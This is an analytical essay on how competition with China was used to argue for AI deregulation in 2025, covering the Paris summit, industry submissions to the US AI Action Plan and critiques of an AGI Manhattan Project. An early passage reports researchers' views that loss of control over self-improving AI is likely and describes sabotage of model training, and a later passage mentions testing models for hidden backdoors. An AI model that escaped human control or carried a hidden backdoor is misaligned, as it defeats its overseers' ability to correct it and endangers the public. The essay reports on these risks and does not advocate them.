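*Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Eric Schmidt, Alexandr Wang and Dan Hendrycks, argued against an AGI Manhattan Project. Schmidt and Wang, who were among the most prominent critics of the idea, came from defence technology. Schmidt had chaired the 2021 national security commission, and Wang ran Scale AI, one of the contractors likely to gain from more military spending on AI. Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety.

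*Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, argued that China would try to stop America from building a system that could dominate it. A giant desert laboratory would be easy to see from space and hard to defend. China could begin by spying on it, then secretly corrupt the training of its models, then attack its cooling systems or power supply, and finally fire missiles at it. Moving the data centres underground would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. The paper called the resulting stand-off, in which each power holds back because it expects the others to sabotage any bid for dominance, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

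They also feared that the project would succeed and its makers would lose control of the AI. Hendrycks and colleagues considered loss of control "highly likely and the default" if AI took over AI research at full speed, perhaps as 10,000 copies that each worked 100 times as fast as a person. They contrasted this with the first atomic test, which in their account makes the Manhattan Project a precedent for testing before release. Some physicists had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, a senior scientist on the project, would accept a risk of no more than three in a million, and the test went ahead after calculations put the risk below that. Officials afraid of losing to China, by contrast, might accept a risk above 10%.

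Hendrycks and colleagues described a "hands-off" strategy whose supporters oppose any requirement on AI companies, even tests for weapons capabilities, because it might "allow China to win". They wrote that this was "neither a credible nor a coherent strategy" from a national security perspective.

Their own alternative, the threat of sabotage, also has weaknesses. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, expected it to slow AI down but not halt it permanently, and warned that it could lead to military escalation. If developers learned to protect their projects from hackers, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which is a far more dangerous basis for peace.

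The other main critique, *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), appeared a month after the commission's report. It accepted two premises of those who want to race, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this, but argued that these premises make racing extremely dangerous. China would either keep up by stealing the project's secrets, as Soviet spies did from the original Manhattan Project, or, if it couldn't, have a strong reason to attack before the work was finished. The advantage would be decisive only if AI improved very quickly, which is also when it would be hardest to control. A handful of Americans in command of such a system could also overpower their own country's democratic institutions.

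Katzke and Futerman concluded that the two governments face a "trust dilemma", in which each prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their illustration, each government scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A government that races alone scores 2, and one that holds back alone scores 0. Holding back is then the better choice for a government that sees more than a one-in-nine chance of the other doing the same, so even imperfect inspections might provide enough assurance. But this result depends on the score for racing alone. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who believed that America could win and then offer China a settlement, would presumably put that score well above 10, which would make racing the better choice whatever China did.

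Kuiken responded to the danger of losing control by saying he would "take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week", though he granted that there were "definitely risks along the way". This is an argument about who should own AGI, and it applies only if AGI can be controlled. His fellow commissioner Randall Schriver told Axios that the administration was not "completely allergic to regulations", and that he would worry more about complacency while China surged ahead. Neither man used the Manhattan Project as a reason to remove safety rules.

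Congress never set up the AGI programme, so supporters of deregulation could reply that these criticisms were aimed at a government project they didn't want either. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) extended the criticism to the policy that Trump did adopt. It argued that removing rules to win the race also risks war and loss of control, because rivals would compete to cut safety practices, and that America might still be overtaken. The paper noted an important doubt about the military danger, raised by the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence. If he is right, China would have less reason to attack and America less reason to race.

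The Sputnik and Manhattan Project comparisons helped justify deregulation but probably did not drive it. Trump's allies had planned to cut AI rules long before R1. The two proposals closest to the historical precedents, the commission's AGI programme and the Genesis Mission, did not call for changes to safety rules.

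## The Paris AI Action Summit of February 2025

Political leaders and technology executives met in Paris for the AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, three weeks after DeepSeek released R1. It was the third in a series of international summits that had initially focused on the dangers of AI. This time the French hosts promoted investment, Vice President JD Vance criticised "excessive regulation", and the United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement. France had already chosen its new direction six months before R1's release, and it was more worried about falling behind America than about China.

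### From safety to action

Britain hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. *From Safety To Action* (Neuillé, 2025) reports that representatives of 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed on a declaration calling for cooperation on the risks of frontier models. These are the most capable general AI models at a given time. Their concerns included criminal misuse and threats to humanity's survival. Britain also announced an AI Safety Institute, the first of several national bodies of this kind. Japan, South Korea and Canada launched theirs at the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024. Leading AI companies made voluntary safety commitments, but neither summit produced binding rules.

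The Seoul organisers had already dropped "safety" from the summit's name and added innovation and inclusion as main themes, and France went further. In July 2024 Anne Bouverot, President Emmanuel Macron's special envoy for AI, explained on a podcast from the Washington AI Network (2024) why her summit would be about "action". She said talk of safety tended to focus on risks and "prevent people from being on the front foot". She wanted to review the existing voluntary commitments rather than add new ones. Her priorities were giving poorer countries access to data and computing power, and preparing workers for changes to their jobs. She doubted that a summit about frontier models would mean much to ordinary citizens, and she didn't mention China.

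A few days later, *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI* (Pouget, 2024) suggested that France was partly trying to oppose the American and British focus on security. A French government commission that Bouverot co-chaired had largely dismissed the most extreme risks as hype. It suspected that fear of these risks would justify barriers to entry and so protect the dominant companies, most of them American. Biden's AI order required American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained powerful models, which the commission called an attempt to slow down foreign AI and reinforce American domination. Six months later, David Sacks complained that the same order had hamstrung American companies.

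France also had Mistral, its leading AI developer, to protect. During negotiations over the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, France joined Germany and Italy in trying to loosen the rules. One argument, according to Neuillé, was that the law could be lethal for the company. GZERO Media's *France puts the AI in laissez-faire* dates France's business-friendly turn to that period, late 2023.

The Paris organisers demoted safety but kept it as one of five themes, under the heading "Trust in AI". The others were public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, and global governance. France also announced its own equivalent of an AI safety institute a week before the summit.

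### Macron's investment and his rules

Macron closed the first day with a pitch to investors. He announced €109 billion of private investment in France over the coming years, much of it for data centres, according to the official text of his speech, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025). He compared this with "some big recent announcements made in the US", presumably Trump's $500 billion infrastructure plan. The two sums were similar per person, since the United States has about five times as many people as France, but both were still only promises.

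Macron had a good case for building data centres in France, which he summed up as "plug, baby, plug", a play on Trump's slogan "drill, baby, drill". Nuclear power stations produced more than three-quarters of France's electricity, the country had exported 90 terawatt-hours the year before, and officials had identified 35 sites for data centres.

On regulation, he promised "We will simplify", saying that Europe was usually too slow and had to synchronise with the rest of the world. He offered investors a "Notre-Dame" approach, named after the cathedral that France had rebuilt quickly after a fire. The government would set a deadline, streamline the procedures and put one person in charge, both for data centres and for approvals to bring AI products to market. He didn't name any safety duty he wanted to remove.

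Macron used competition as a reason for lighter rules, but he measured France and Europe against the United States. He mentioned China twice in his speech, first as a country whose companies he wanted to work with, and then, alongside America and India, as a place where buyers prefer domestic technology. Gulf Times' *France, EU promise to cut red tape on tech at AI summit* also traced the pressure on Europe to Washington, where Trump had discarded Biden's AI rules.

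The next day, shortly after Vance had spoken and left the hall, Macron put more weight on the need for rules. "We need these rules for AI to move forward," he said, according to Oman Observer's *AI development 'needs rules', says Macron* (2025). DW reported his argument that people would reject AI as unreliable if regulation didn't give them grounds to trust it. On this view, some rules help a country compete, which contradicts the third step of the China argument, that rules hold companies back.

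### What Vance argued

Vance spoke for about fifteen minutes on the morning of 11 February. He began *Remarks* (Vance, 2025) by saying that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety. He made four promises: American AI would remain the world's gold standard, the administration would avoid excessive regulation, AI would stay free of ideological bias, and American workers would benefit. He also gave five arguments against regulation.

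| Argument | Vance's version | Does it depend on China? |
|---|---|---|
| The industry is young | Excessive rules could kill it just as it takes off | No |
| Incumbents want rules | Large companies ask for safety regulation that may serve only themselves | No |
| European laws burden American firms | Content and privacy laws impose heavy costs, and some firms respond by blocking European users | No |
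| Rules can become censorship | Governments should not keep adults from opinions they consider misinformation | No |
| Worrying about safety distracts from building | Power stations and chip factories will win the future | Only by implication, because winning suggests a rival |

The first four arguments would be no stronger or weaker if China had no AI industry. The argument about incumbents is even in tension with the China argument. Established companies build most of America's leading models, so it is less obvious that safety rules that strengthened them would make America lose its lead. The evidence for Vance's suspicion was mixed. Anthropic had cautiously supported California's SB 1047, but Google, Meta and OpenAI had all opposed it. The French commission had shared his suspicion, though it wanted to protect European companies from American incumbents.

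Vance's complaints about Europe concerned the Digital Services Act, which governs how online platforms handle harmful and illegal content, and the GDPR, a privacy law. Neither is AI safety regulation. He never named the AI Act, although its first provisions had taken effect nine days earlier. He said some foreign governments were considering "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, and that America "cannot and will not accept that". The China argument would have been hard to apply to these laws, because Chinese companies that serve European users must follow them too.

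Vance did not name China or DeepSeek in the speech. About two-thirds of the way through, he spent roughly a minute and a half on "hostile foreign adversaries" and "authoritarian regimes". He said they had used AI to censor speech, spy on people and rewrite history, and that some had stolen the technology. He also warned against cheap, subsidised exports such as security cameras and 5G equipment, saying that a country that bought from such regimes was chaining itself to an "authoritarian master". China was clearly the main country he had in mind, since it is a leading exporter of both products.

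From this he concluded that America should protect its chips and AI from theft, close the routes adversaries used to acquire them, and persuade its allies not to buy from those regimes. These are reasons for trade restrictions and for buying American technology. Vance never connected them to his case against safety rules, for instance by saying that a testing requirement would let an authoritarian country catch up. He ended the passage by saying that "if you aren't paying for the product, you are the product". This may have been a dig at DeepSeek's free assistant, though people have long said the same about American social media.

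Vance still framed AI as a race. He said America led in AI and meant to stay ahead, and that the future was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He ended by warning that if "we" held back, it would alter the future of the project begun by the American founders and their French ally, the Marquis de Lafayette. Anyone who already believed in a race with China could infer that holding back would help China. Dawn reported the speech as a warning to European allies and to rivals like China. The Associated Press report *JD Vance rails against 'excessive' AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (Los Angeles Times, 2025) treated Europe as the main target, which is closer to the text of the speech.

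Vance may have avoided naming China out of politeness, since a Chinese vice premier, Zhang Guoqing, was attending. The China argument also suited his audience poorly, because European governments had little reason to spare American companies from regulation so that America could beat China. He needed to persuade them that the rules were bad for Europe too, or that enforcing them would anger Washington.

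### The final statement and its signatories

The summit's statement called for "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The copy that the Prime Minister of Canada published lists 58 countries as signatories, among them China, France, India, Germany and Japan, as well as the European Union and the African Union Commission. It sets six priorities:

- wider access to AI
- AI that is open, ethical, safe and trustworthy
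- innovation without excessive market concentration
- good effects on jobs
- environmental sustainability
- international cooperation on governance

The signatories also welcomed practical projects, including a platform to support AI in the public interest and an observatory to track how much energy AI uses.

The signatories of the summit's statement said little about severe risks and didn't mention weapons or loss of control. They praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the voluntary commitments that companies had made there, and promised to keep addressing AI's risks to "information integrity". The statement didn't require any company to test a model or report an incident, so a government could refuse to sign it without rejecting any AI safety regulation.

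Vance's speech had little chance to influence the wording of the summit statement. The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), a note to member governments dated 7 February, already contained a text for adoption at the summit.

The United States declined to explain its refusal to sign, the Law Gazette reported. Worldcrunch said the American delegation refused to commit to "sustainable and inclusive" AI. The administration probably disliked both words, having just cancelled many of Biden's climate and diversity policies. According to PYMNTS, a source close to the organisers told reporters that the refusal was expected because of America's resistance to strict regulation. Nobody in the administration cited China's signature as a reason. It might have been one, but the Biden administration had endorsed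 the Bletchley declaration alongside China.

The British government said it agreed with much of the statement but did not sign because it found too little "practical clarity" on global governance and thought the statement had not properly addressed "harder questions" about national security. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, told the BBC it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with (BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). Britain had signed separate agreements at the summit on sustainability and cybersecurity, so it presumably did not object to sustainable AI itself.

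Many people suspected that Britain was following America, but the prime minister's office denied it. "This isn't about the US," a spokesman said in The Independent's *AI communique did not reflect UK's stance on 'opportunity and security'* (2025), adding that the decision concerned Britain's own national interest. A government would probably say this even if it were untrue, but the explanation was the same in July 2025, when Twycross (2025), a British minister, repeated it almost word for word in a letter to a member of the House of Lords. Twycross added that the government still intended to legislate on AI. Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* also casts doubt on the idea that Britain refused mainly to please Trump, and points to possible domestic causes, such as the government's hopes that AI would bring economic growth.

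If the British account is true, Britain found the text too weak on security, which is nearly the opposite of Vance's complaint that governments worried too much about safety. Britain's published reasons do not include competition with China. "National security" could cover Chinese espionage or cyberattacks, but a government worried about those would have wanted a tougher statement.

### Reactions to the summit

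People who worried about catastrophic risks were disappointed with the hosts as well as with Vance. The International AI Safety Report, a scientific review of advanced AI's capabilities and risks, had appeared shortly before the summit. Wildeford complained in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit* that the organisers had relegated it to a side event and ignored it. He praised Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI for their new voluntary safety commitments and asked where Mistral's were.

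Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity". He wanted the next one to focus on three issues: the need for democracies to stay ahead, the risks of AI, and its effects on the economy (Euronews, 2025). Amodei was at least as concerned about authoritarian rivals as Vance was, but he listed them alongside the safety problems that Vance had set aside.

In *The Paris AI Summit*, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green welcomed the move away from "AI safety" rhetoric about threats to humanity's survival, but they too thought the summit had missed its chance to improve global governance. Christy Hoffman, who heads the international union federation UNI Global Union, warned of a more immediate threat, that AI could displace many millions of workers within five years, according to Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025).

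Vance's supporters praised him for turning away from AI safety and precautionary regulation. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the speech a "full-throated rejection" of European-style precautionary regulation. R Street instead wanted "permissionless innovation", which lets companies release new technology without first proving it safe. Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, welcomed a "much-needed paradigm shift" away from treating AI as inherently a safety issue. Both organisations had favoured light regulation well before R1, and Vance was now arguing for it abroad.

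### Europe, America and the missing China argument

DeepSeek may have had small effects on the summit, such as making investors and ministers more anxious to move quickly. But it was also encouraging in Paris, because a Chinese start-up had shown that a company outside America could get close to the leaders, and France wanted to do the same. Neuillé suggested that the panic over R1 might increase interest in cheaper open-source models, which would help Mistral.

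Many governments also wanted access to AI, which was a simpler reason to prefer Macron's agenda. Pouget had noticed in 2024 that many countries' biggest concern was missing out on AI's benefits. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that in consultations for a later international dialogue on AI governance, governments were the only group to rank help with building their AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. A host who wanted many signatures had good reason to talk about access, regardless of what China was doing.

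France had been trying to soften European AI rules since 2023, when Biden was still president, and Trump had promised to revoke Biden's AI order for reasons other than China. These facts make it less likely that fear of China influenced Europe indirectly, with Trump cutting AI rules to beat China and Europeans then feeling they had to keep up with him.

The "beat China" argument probably did not cause the summit's turn away from safety, and neither Macron nor Vance used it to justify that turn. Macron wanted to catch up with the United States, and Vance wanted to protect American companies from European laws. Macron's promise to simplify rules did resemble the argument, but with the United States as the rival that Europe must not fall behind.

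## Industry submissions to the US AI Action Plan

On 6 February 2025, five days before Vance's speech in Paris, the White House asked the public what to include in the AI Action Plan that Trump had ordered in January. Many replies made the China argument, which was missing in Paris. OpenAI wrote that state AI laws would help China, and Meta wrote that export controls on open-weight models would do so. Anthropic cited the rivalry with China to argue for government testing and tighter controls on chips. The White House published the Plan in July, and it gave each of these companies part of what it wanted.

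### The request and the 10,068 replies

The request for submissions came from the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president. OSTP said the Plan would strengthen America's position in AI and "prevent unnecessarily burdensome requirements from hindering private sector innovation", according to *America crafts an AI action plan*, a column in the technology newsletter Platformer. Shortly before the 15 March deadline, Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025) reported that officials were already prioritizing victory over China and dismantling Biden's safety policies. Companies that wanted fewer rules could easily see that arguments about beating China would be welcome, so their submissions are better evidence of what they thought would persuade the government than of what they believed.

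The White House (2025) published the replies in April. There were 10,068, about 93% of them from individuals, according to IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), a think tank analysis that used AI to read the replies. Most of these people wrote a few hostile lines, and about 95% of them were concerned with copyright, often because it matters to artists. IFP identified 721 replies from organisations as the most likely to contain substantial policy ideas, and counted 4,784 separate recommendations.

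IFP found that companies developing frontier models concentrated on infrastructure, deregulation and America's role abroad. They tended to avoid ethics, civil rights and evidence of risks, although all the replies together included 605 recommendations on gathering such evidence, for instance through standard tests and incident reports. But the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit that works on managing the most serious security risks, sent its own reply, *FMF Response* (2025).

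### OpenAI's offer

OpenAI (2025) submitted a 15-page response on 13 March under the name of Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs. Lehane warned that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake America by 2030. He rated DeepSeek's R1 "at best on par" with several American models, but took it as a sign that the American lead was narrow and shrinking.

Lehane said China had four advantages. Its government could quickly mobilise money, energy and engineers, and it could press countries that needed infrastructure funding to adopt Chinese AI. He said China also benefited from the "regulatory arbitrage" that American states were creating by writing their own AI laws, and from the "copyright arbitrage" that democracies were creating when they did not clearly allow companies to train AI on protected works.

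Lehane used "regulatory arbitrage" to mean that Chinese companies would benefit because states could enforce their laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. The term usually means moving a business to wherever the rules are lightest, which the Chinese companies would not need to do.

Lehane counted 781 AI bills that state legislators had proposed that year. He suggested that companies could choose to work with federal agencies through a single "front door", perhaps a redesigned version of the AI Safety Institute that Biden had set up in the Commerce Department. Companies would keep the government informed about risks and new capabilities, and agencies would provide secure places for testing. In return, the companies would receive intelligence about foreign threats, an easier path to government contracts and protection from liability, including preemption of state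 rules on "frontier model security". His example of such a rule was SB 1047, the California testing bill that Newsom had vetoed the previous September. In a footnote, he acknowledged that preemption would need an act of Congress.

The bargain favoured the companies. Several already had voluntary testing agreements with the AI Safety Institute, so they would have received legal protection for doing roughly what they did anyway. Lehane described participation as "purely voluntary and optional", and did not propose requiring companies to run particular tests or hold back models that failed them.

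In its letter against SB 1047, OpenAI had wanted the federal government to regulate frontier models, but seven months later it proposed a voluntary federal scheme. Meyer (2025), in *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules*, noted that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had often asked for regulation and that the new framework would not set any rules.

### Would state laws have helped China?

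The arbitrage claim holds only if state laws slow American developers while Chinese ones escape a similar burden.

Lehane was right that states would struggle to enforce some laws against Chinese companies, namely those about how companies develop models, such as SB 1047. The problem matters much less for laws about how people use models. If a state bans discrimination by hiring software, for example, an American employer must obey whether its software runs on an American or a Chinese model, so the law gives the Chinese developer no advantage.

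The figure of 781 bills includes both of these kinds of law. It came from an online tool that tracked every pending AI bill, according to EMEA Tribune's *Google calls for weakened copyright and export rules in AI policy proposal* (2025). The R Street Institute had counted 741 a week earlier, and Meyer noted that many of them overlapped. Texas and California, for instance, were both considering bills on discrimination by AI. Most state bills never become law, and no state had a law in force that required companies to test frontier models.

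OpenAI wrote that state laws "could" impose burdens and "may" hinder competitiveness, but it did not estimate the cost of compliance. The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, gave better evidence in its reply, saying that its members had already struggled with a patchwork of state privacy laws. Just Security, a law and policy journal that compared the main submissions, quotes the passage. But the privacy example shows that differing laws make it harder to sell services across the country, not that they make it harder to build a better model.

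OpenAI came closest to explaining how state laws might hold back American models when it said they might reduce the amount and quality of training data, but it did not name any law that would do so. Such laws also could not explain why the American lead had shrunk, because DeepSeek had caught up with OpenAI's o1 while no state yet had a testing law.

Lehane contrasted American rules with a lack of Chinese ones, yet he also called DeepSeek "state-controlled" and said Chinese law forced it to hand over user data. A company under that much control may receive subsidies, but it must also satisfy officials who can interfere with its products. Arbitrage depends on the difference between the two countries' regulatory burdens, and OpenAI discussed only the American burden.

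The bigger problem is that the difficulty of enforcing state laws in China does not justify preempting them, since a federal testing law would be just as hard to enforce in Hangzhou as a Californian one. If it did, it would equally justify having no federal rules for developers at all. The complaint about a patchwork of state laws supports having one national standard, which would solve the problem. Lehane combined the two complaints to ask for preemption without a binding national standard, which neither supports alone.

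Governments could also address unequal enforcement by banning products that escape the rules. Lehane himself suggested that data centres in America's closest partner countries might have to exclude Chinese chips, and Chinese models that created security risks. Wherever such a ban worked, Chinese developers could not benefit from lighter regulation.

### The copyright argument

OpenAI made its most dramatic use of the China argument about copyright law, which is not AI safety regulation. The American doctrine of fair use allows people to use protected works without permission in some circumstances, and courts were still deciding whether it covered AI training. OpenAI wrote that if Chinese developers had free access to data and American companies lost fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over". It wanted the government to intervene in court cases where necessary and to discourage other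 countries from applying stricter copyright rules to American companies.

The arbitrage claim is more convincing for copyright than for state safety laws. A developer in China can train a model on American books and films with little fear of an American court, and access to training data directly affects the model. Even so, a company that lost fair use could still buy licences, as more than 400 people in the film industry, among them Ben Stiller and Cynthia Erivo, pointed out in their submission. Platformer's columnist thought it "absurd" to claim that paying for data would immediately lose America the race. He disclosed conflicts of interest: his boyfriend works at Anthropic, and he co-hosts a podcast for The New York Times, which was suing OpenAI. But licences for millions of works would take a long time to negotiate, and some owners would refuse. OpenAI could reasonably say that losing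 fair use would hurt, but it did not show that the damage would decide the race.

### How the other companies used the race

Google also wanted Congress to preempt state laws on frontier models, but it relied less on arguments about China. Just Security quotes Google's argument that a "fragmented regulatory environment" would slow AI development and that regulating such models was "properly a federal prerogative". Maginative's *Google Pushes for Pro-Innovation AI Policy* contrasts Google's emphasis on economic growth with OpenAI's picture of a geopolitical battle. Google also argued that developers should supply information about their models but should not be liable when customers misused them.

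Andreessen Horowitz asked for the lightest regulation. *The People Have Spoken*, a Harvard working paper on the submissions (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025), quotes the firm's complaint about "onerous regulatory hoops based on speculative fear". The firm wanted the government to punish people who used AI to do harm instead of regulating the mathematics inside a model. It based its case for federal control on Congress's power over interstate commerce, since developers sell their models across state lines, and this argument does not depend on competition with China.

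Meta cited competition with China mainly to defend its practice of publishing model weights. In a passage quoted by Platformer, it wrote that open models were essential to beat China and that export controls on them would let companies like DeepSeek "set the AI standard on which the world builds". This argument has some merit, since developers in countries without American models would probably use Chinese ones. But Platformer pointed out that Meta didn't mention that researchers had used its own open model, Llama, to build applications for the Chinese military. Meta also complained about state laws and asked Trump to declare by executive order that AI training is fair use.

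Microsoft also worried about adversaries, naming China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, but drew less sweeping conclusions about regulation. According to Carvão and colleagues, the company wanted American defence and intelligence agencies to adopt American models, and argued that people would use AI widely only if they trusted it. It therefore asked for proper funding for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops ways to measure and test technology. Microsoft favoured voluntary standards over binding safety rules, but it did not argue that testing would help China.

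Anthropic (2025) drew a lesson from DeepSeek that was nearly the opposite of OpenAI's. Its staff tested R1 and found that it answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the user clearly meant harm. The company did not think R1 knew enough to be a serious danger, but it worried that a later model might, and that the government would be unable to tell. It asked the administration to keep the AI Safety Institute, and to have NIST work with intelligence and defence agencies on security tests for both American and foreign models. If these tests produced evidence of critical risks, it wrote, developers "like Anthropic should be required" to run tests themselves.

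Carvão and colleagues describe this as a call for mandatory evaluations, which slightly overstates it, because Anthropic made the requirement conditional on evidence the government had not yet collected. It was still the clearest offer by a leading developer to accept a binding safety rule.

Anthropic made more specific requests on export controls. It wanted to stop Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. The H20 was weaker than the best American chips for initial training but very good at generating text, which had become more important for training reasoning models such as R1. Under Biden's last export rule, buyers in many countries could order up to about 1,700 advanced chips, worth some $40 million, without a review. Anthropic thought smugglers could exploit this and wanted a lower limit. It also asked for better security at American laboratories, since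 a thief who copied a finished model would benefit from the restricted chips without buying any.

These proposals suited Anthropic too, because it does not publish its models' weights and chip controls hold back some of its competitors. But it accepted the possibility of a testing requirement that would apply to it, which is some evidence that it took the risks seriously.

Groups outside the industry also used the rivalry with China to support their proposals. The Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank, suggested that America quickly release versions of Chinese open models with the hidden censorship removed, Just Security reports. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, opposed restrictions on open models, arguing partly that foreign adversaries would otherwise take the lead. It also wanted stronger safeguards on the government's own use of AI. Concern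 about China appeared in almost every submission that Just Security examined, regardless of the policies proposed.

### Old requests with a new reason

Platformer observed that OpenAI and Meta used DeepSeek's rise to justify policies they had sought before DeepSeek was well known. OpenAI's documents support this. When it announced its submission, OpenAI (2025) said that all the proposals came from the "Economic Blueprint" it had released in January, except for an updated copyright section. OpenAI had also called for federal policy in place of state laws during the fight over SB 1047.

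OpenAI opposed state safety laws before DeepSeek released R1, so R1 could not have led it to conclude that those laws were too dangerous. The companies may still be sincere, since a new rival can be a good additional reason for an old policy.

Platformer also found that the companies now said very little about safety. It counted the word once in OpenAI's submission, once in Google's and not at all in Meta's. The count for OpenAI is too low, because Lehane wrote of the AI Safety Institute, "safety and security standards bodies" and "pro-growth safety and security policies". The observation still holds, since three or four mentions in 15 pages are few for a company that had praised Biden's order only seven months earlier.

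### What researchers learned from the comments

Carvão and colleagues tried to classify all the replies with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, sorting them by type of sender and giving each up to two of six "worldview" labels. In a trial, Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo agreed about 99% of the time on the type of sender and about 85% of the time on worldview. The researchers chose Gemini because it was much cheaper, then refined its instructions. They discarded 485 replies as unserious, off-topic or vague, which left 9,583. Large technology companies had sent 16 of these, and smaller technology companies and venture capital firms 249. The researchers classed the other 9,318 as civil society.

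The study can't be used to measure how often people cited China to argue against regulation, because its labelling instructions partly assumed that link. The researchers defined an "Accelerationist" as someone who favours speed and deregulation, and gave "compete with China" as a phrase typical of that view. They also told Gemini to choose "National Security Hawk" when a reply stressed American leadership in international competition or a global AI race. A reply that cited China to ask for safety tests could therefore have been labelled accelerationist for its wording or hawkish for its theme. The researchers warned Gemini not to rely on key phrases alone, but did not ask it to record whether the sender wanted more rules or fewer.

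Agreement between two language models is also weak evidence of accuracy, because both can make the same mistake. The "civil society" category is very broad. It includes private individuals and civil rights groups, but also the US Chamber of Commerce and JPMorgan Chase, so comparing it with "industry" understates how much businesses agreed on.

Carvão and colleagues learned more from 45 replies they read closely themselves. They found that companies broadly agreed on American leadership and light regulation but disagreed about open models, export controls and how much work was needed to earn public trust. Even these findings call for some caution, because the paper quotes Anthropic as warning that the theft of one model could "collapse the export control regime", whereas Anthropic wrote that it could "significantly harm" that regime.

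*Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) used topic modelling, a statistical method that finds themes from words that tend to occur together, to compare the themes in the replies with those in the finished Plan. Individuals were most concerned about AI's effects on life, while other groups wrote more about developing it. The Plan mainly reflected the private sector's concerns about security, policy and development.

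This is evidence about whose topics the White House took up, but it doesn't show that companies changed the government's mind. Meta and Anthropic both wrote about export controls but wanted opposite things, so a shared topic need not mean agreement. The topics may also overlap because the companies were answering a request that officials had written.

### What the Plan granted

The White House published the Plan on 23 July 2025 under the title "Winning the Race". Its official summary, *America's AI Action Plan*, describes a race for "global dominance", and in the preamble Trump wrote of "global competitors" racing to exploit AI (quoted in Carvão 2025). The table compares the main requests with what the companies and other organisations received.

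| Request | Who made it | Result in the Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption of state AI laws | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz | No, but agencies may limit funds for states with burdensome rules |
| Protection from liability | OpenAI, Google | No general protection, only a review of past federal consumer cases |
| Fair use for AI training | OpenAI, Google, Meta | Not mentioned |
| Freedom to publish open-weight models | Meta | Yes, with federal encouragement |
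| Government tests for security risks | Anthropic and, as part of its voluntary scheme, OpenAI | Yes, in partnership with developers |
| A duty to test if evidence shows critical risks | Anthropic | No |
| Tighter chip export controls | Anthropic | In part: better enforcement, but nothing on the H20 |
| Faster permits and more electricity | Most large developers | Yes |
| A privacy law and safeguards for high-risk uses | Many organisations | No |

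The White House wrote that federal AI money should not go to states with "burdensome AI regulations that waste these funds", but that Washington should not interfere with "prudent laws" that did not unduly restrict innovation. The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal spending, was to make sure that agencies considered a state's "AI regulatory climate" when they awarded discretionary AI funds, and limited the funding if the state's rules might make it less effective. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting and telephone networks, was to examine whether state AI laws interfered with its work. None of these clauses mentions China. The White House justified them by saying that AI was too important to "smother in bureaucracy at this early stage".

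The clauses were much weaker than the preemption OpenAI had requested. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, explained that a plan from OSTP does not have the force of law. Congress had just refused to pass a moratorium on state AI laws, so the White House could use only the powers agencies already had.

CFO Dive noted that the White House did not define "burdensome" rules or "AI-related" funds. This made the threat to withhold funding harder to carry out, but also harder for states to ignore, because legislators could not know which laws might cost their state money. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union called it "a significant threat". Just Security pointed out that Congress normally uses money to persuade states to adopt federal standards. The White House was using it to persuade them to have no rules, without offering a federal standard.

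The Plan was more favourable to testing. It gave the main role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute, which would work with developers to check whether frontier models could help people carry out cyberattacks or make weapons. The center would also check Chinese models for hidden backdoors and Communist Party propaganda. Like Anthropic, the White House used the AI race as a reason for testing. It reasoned that because America was ahead, dangers in American models were a preview of what its adversaries would soon have.

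No AI developer had to take part, however. The White House was stricter with biologists. It wanted every institution receiving federal research money to order synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened for dangerous sequences and checked their customers. It also asked for enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". The United States competes with China in biotechnology too, so officials evidently did not think every binding safety rule would make the country lose a race.

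Anthropic said that many of the Plan's recommendations reflected its submission, though it still wanted strict export controls and transparency standards. The IAPP compared the Plan with comments from 755 organisations and found that requests for education, data centres and cooperation with industry had largely succeeded. The White House left out copyright, privacy law and safeguards for high-risk uses, which were common concerns in the comments. Few organisations had prioritised fighting "woke AI", but the Plan featured it prominently and Trump signed an order on it the day the Plan was released.

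The strength of a company's appeal to China also did not predict its success. OpenAI warned that the AI race would be "over" without fair use, but the Plan did not mention copyright, although Trump spoke in favour of flexible fair use when he announced it. The Plan did support faster permits, which almost every large developer had requested and the administration had supported since January.

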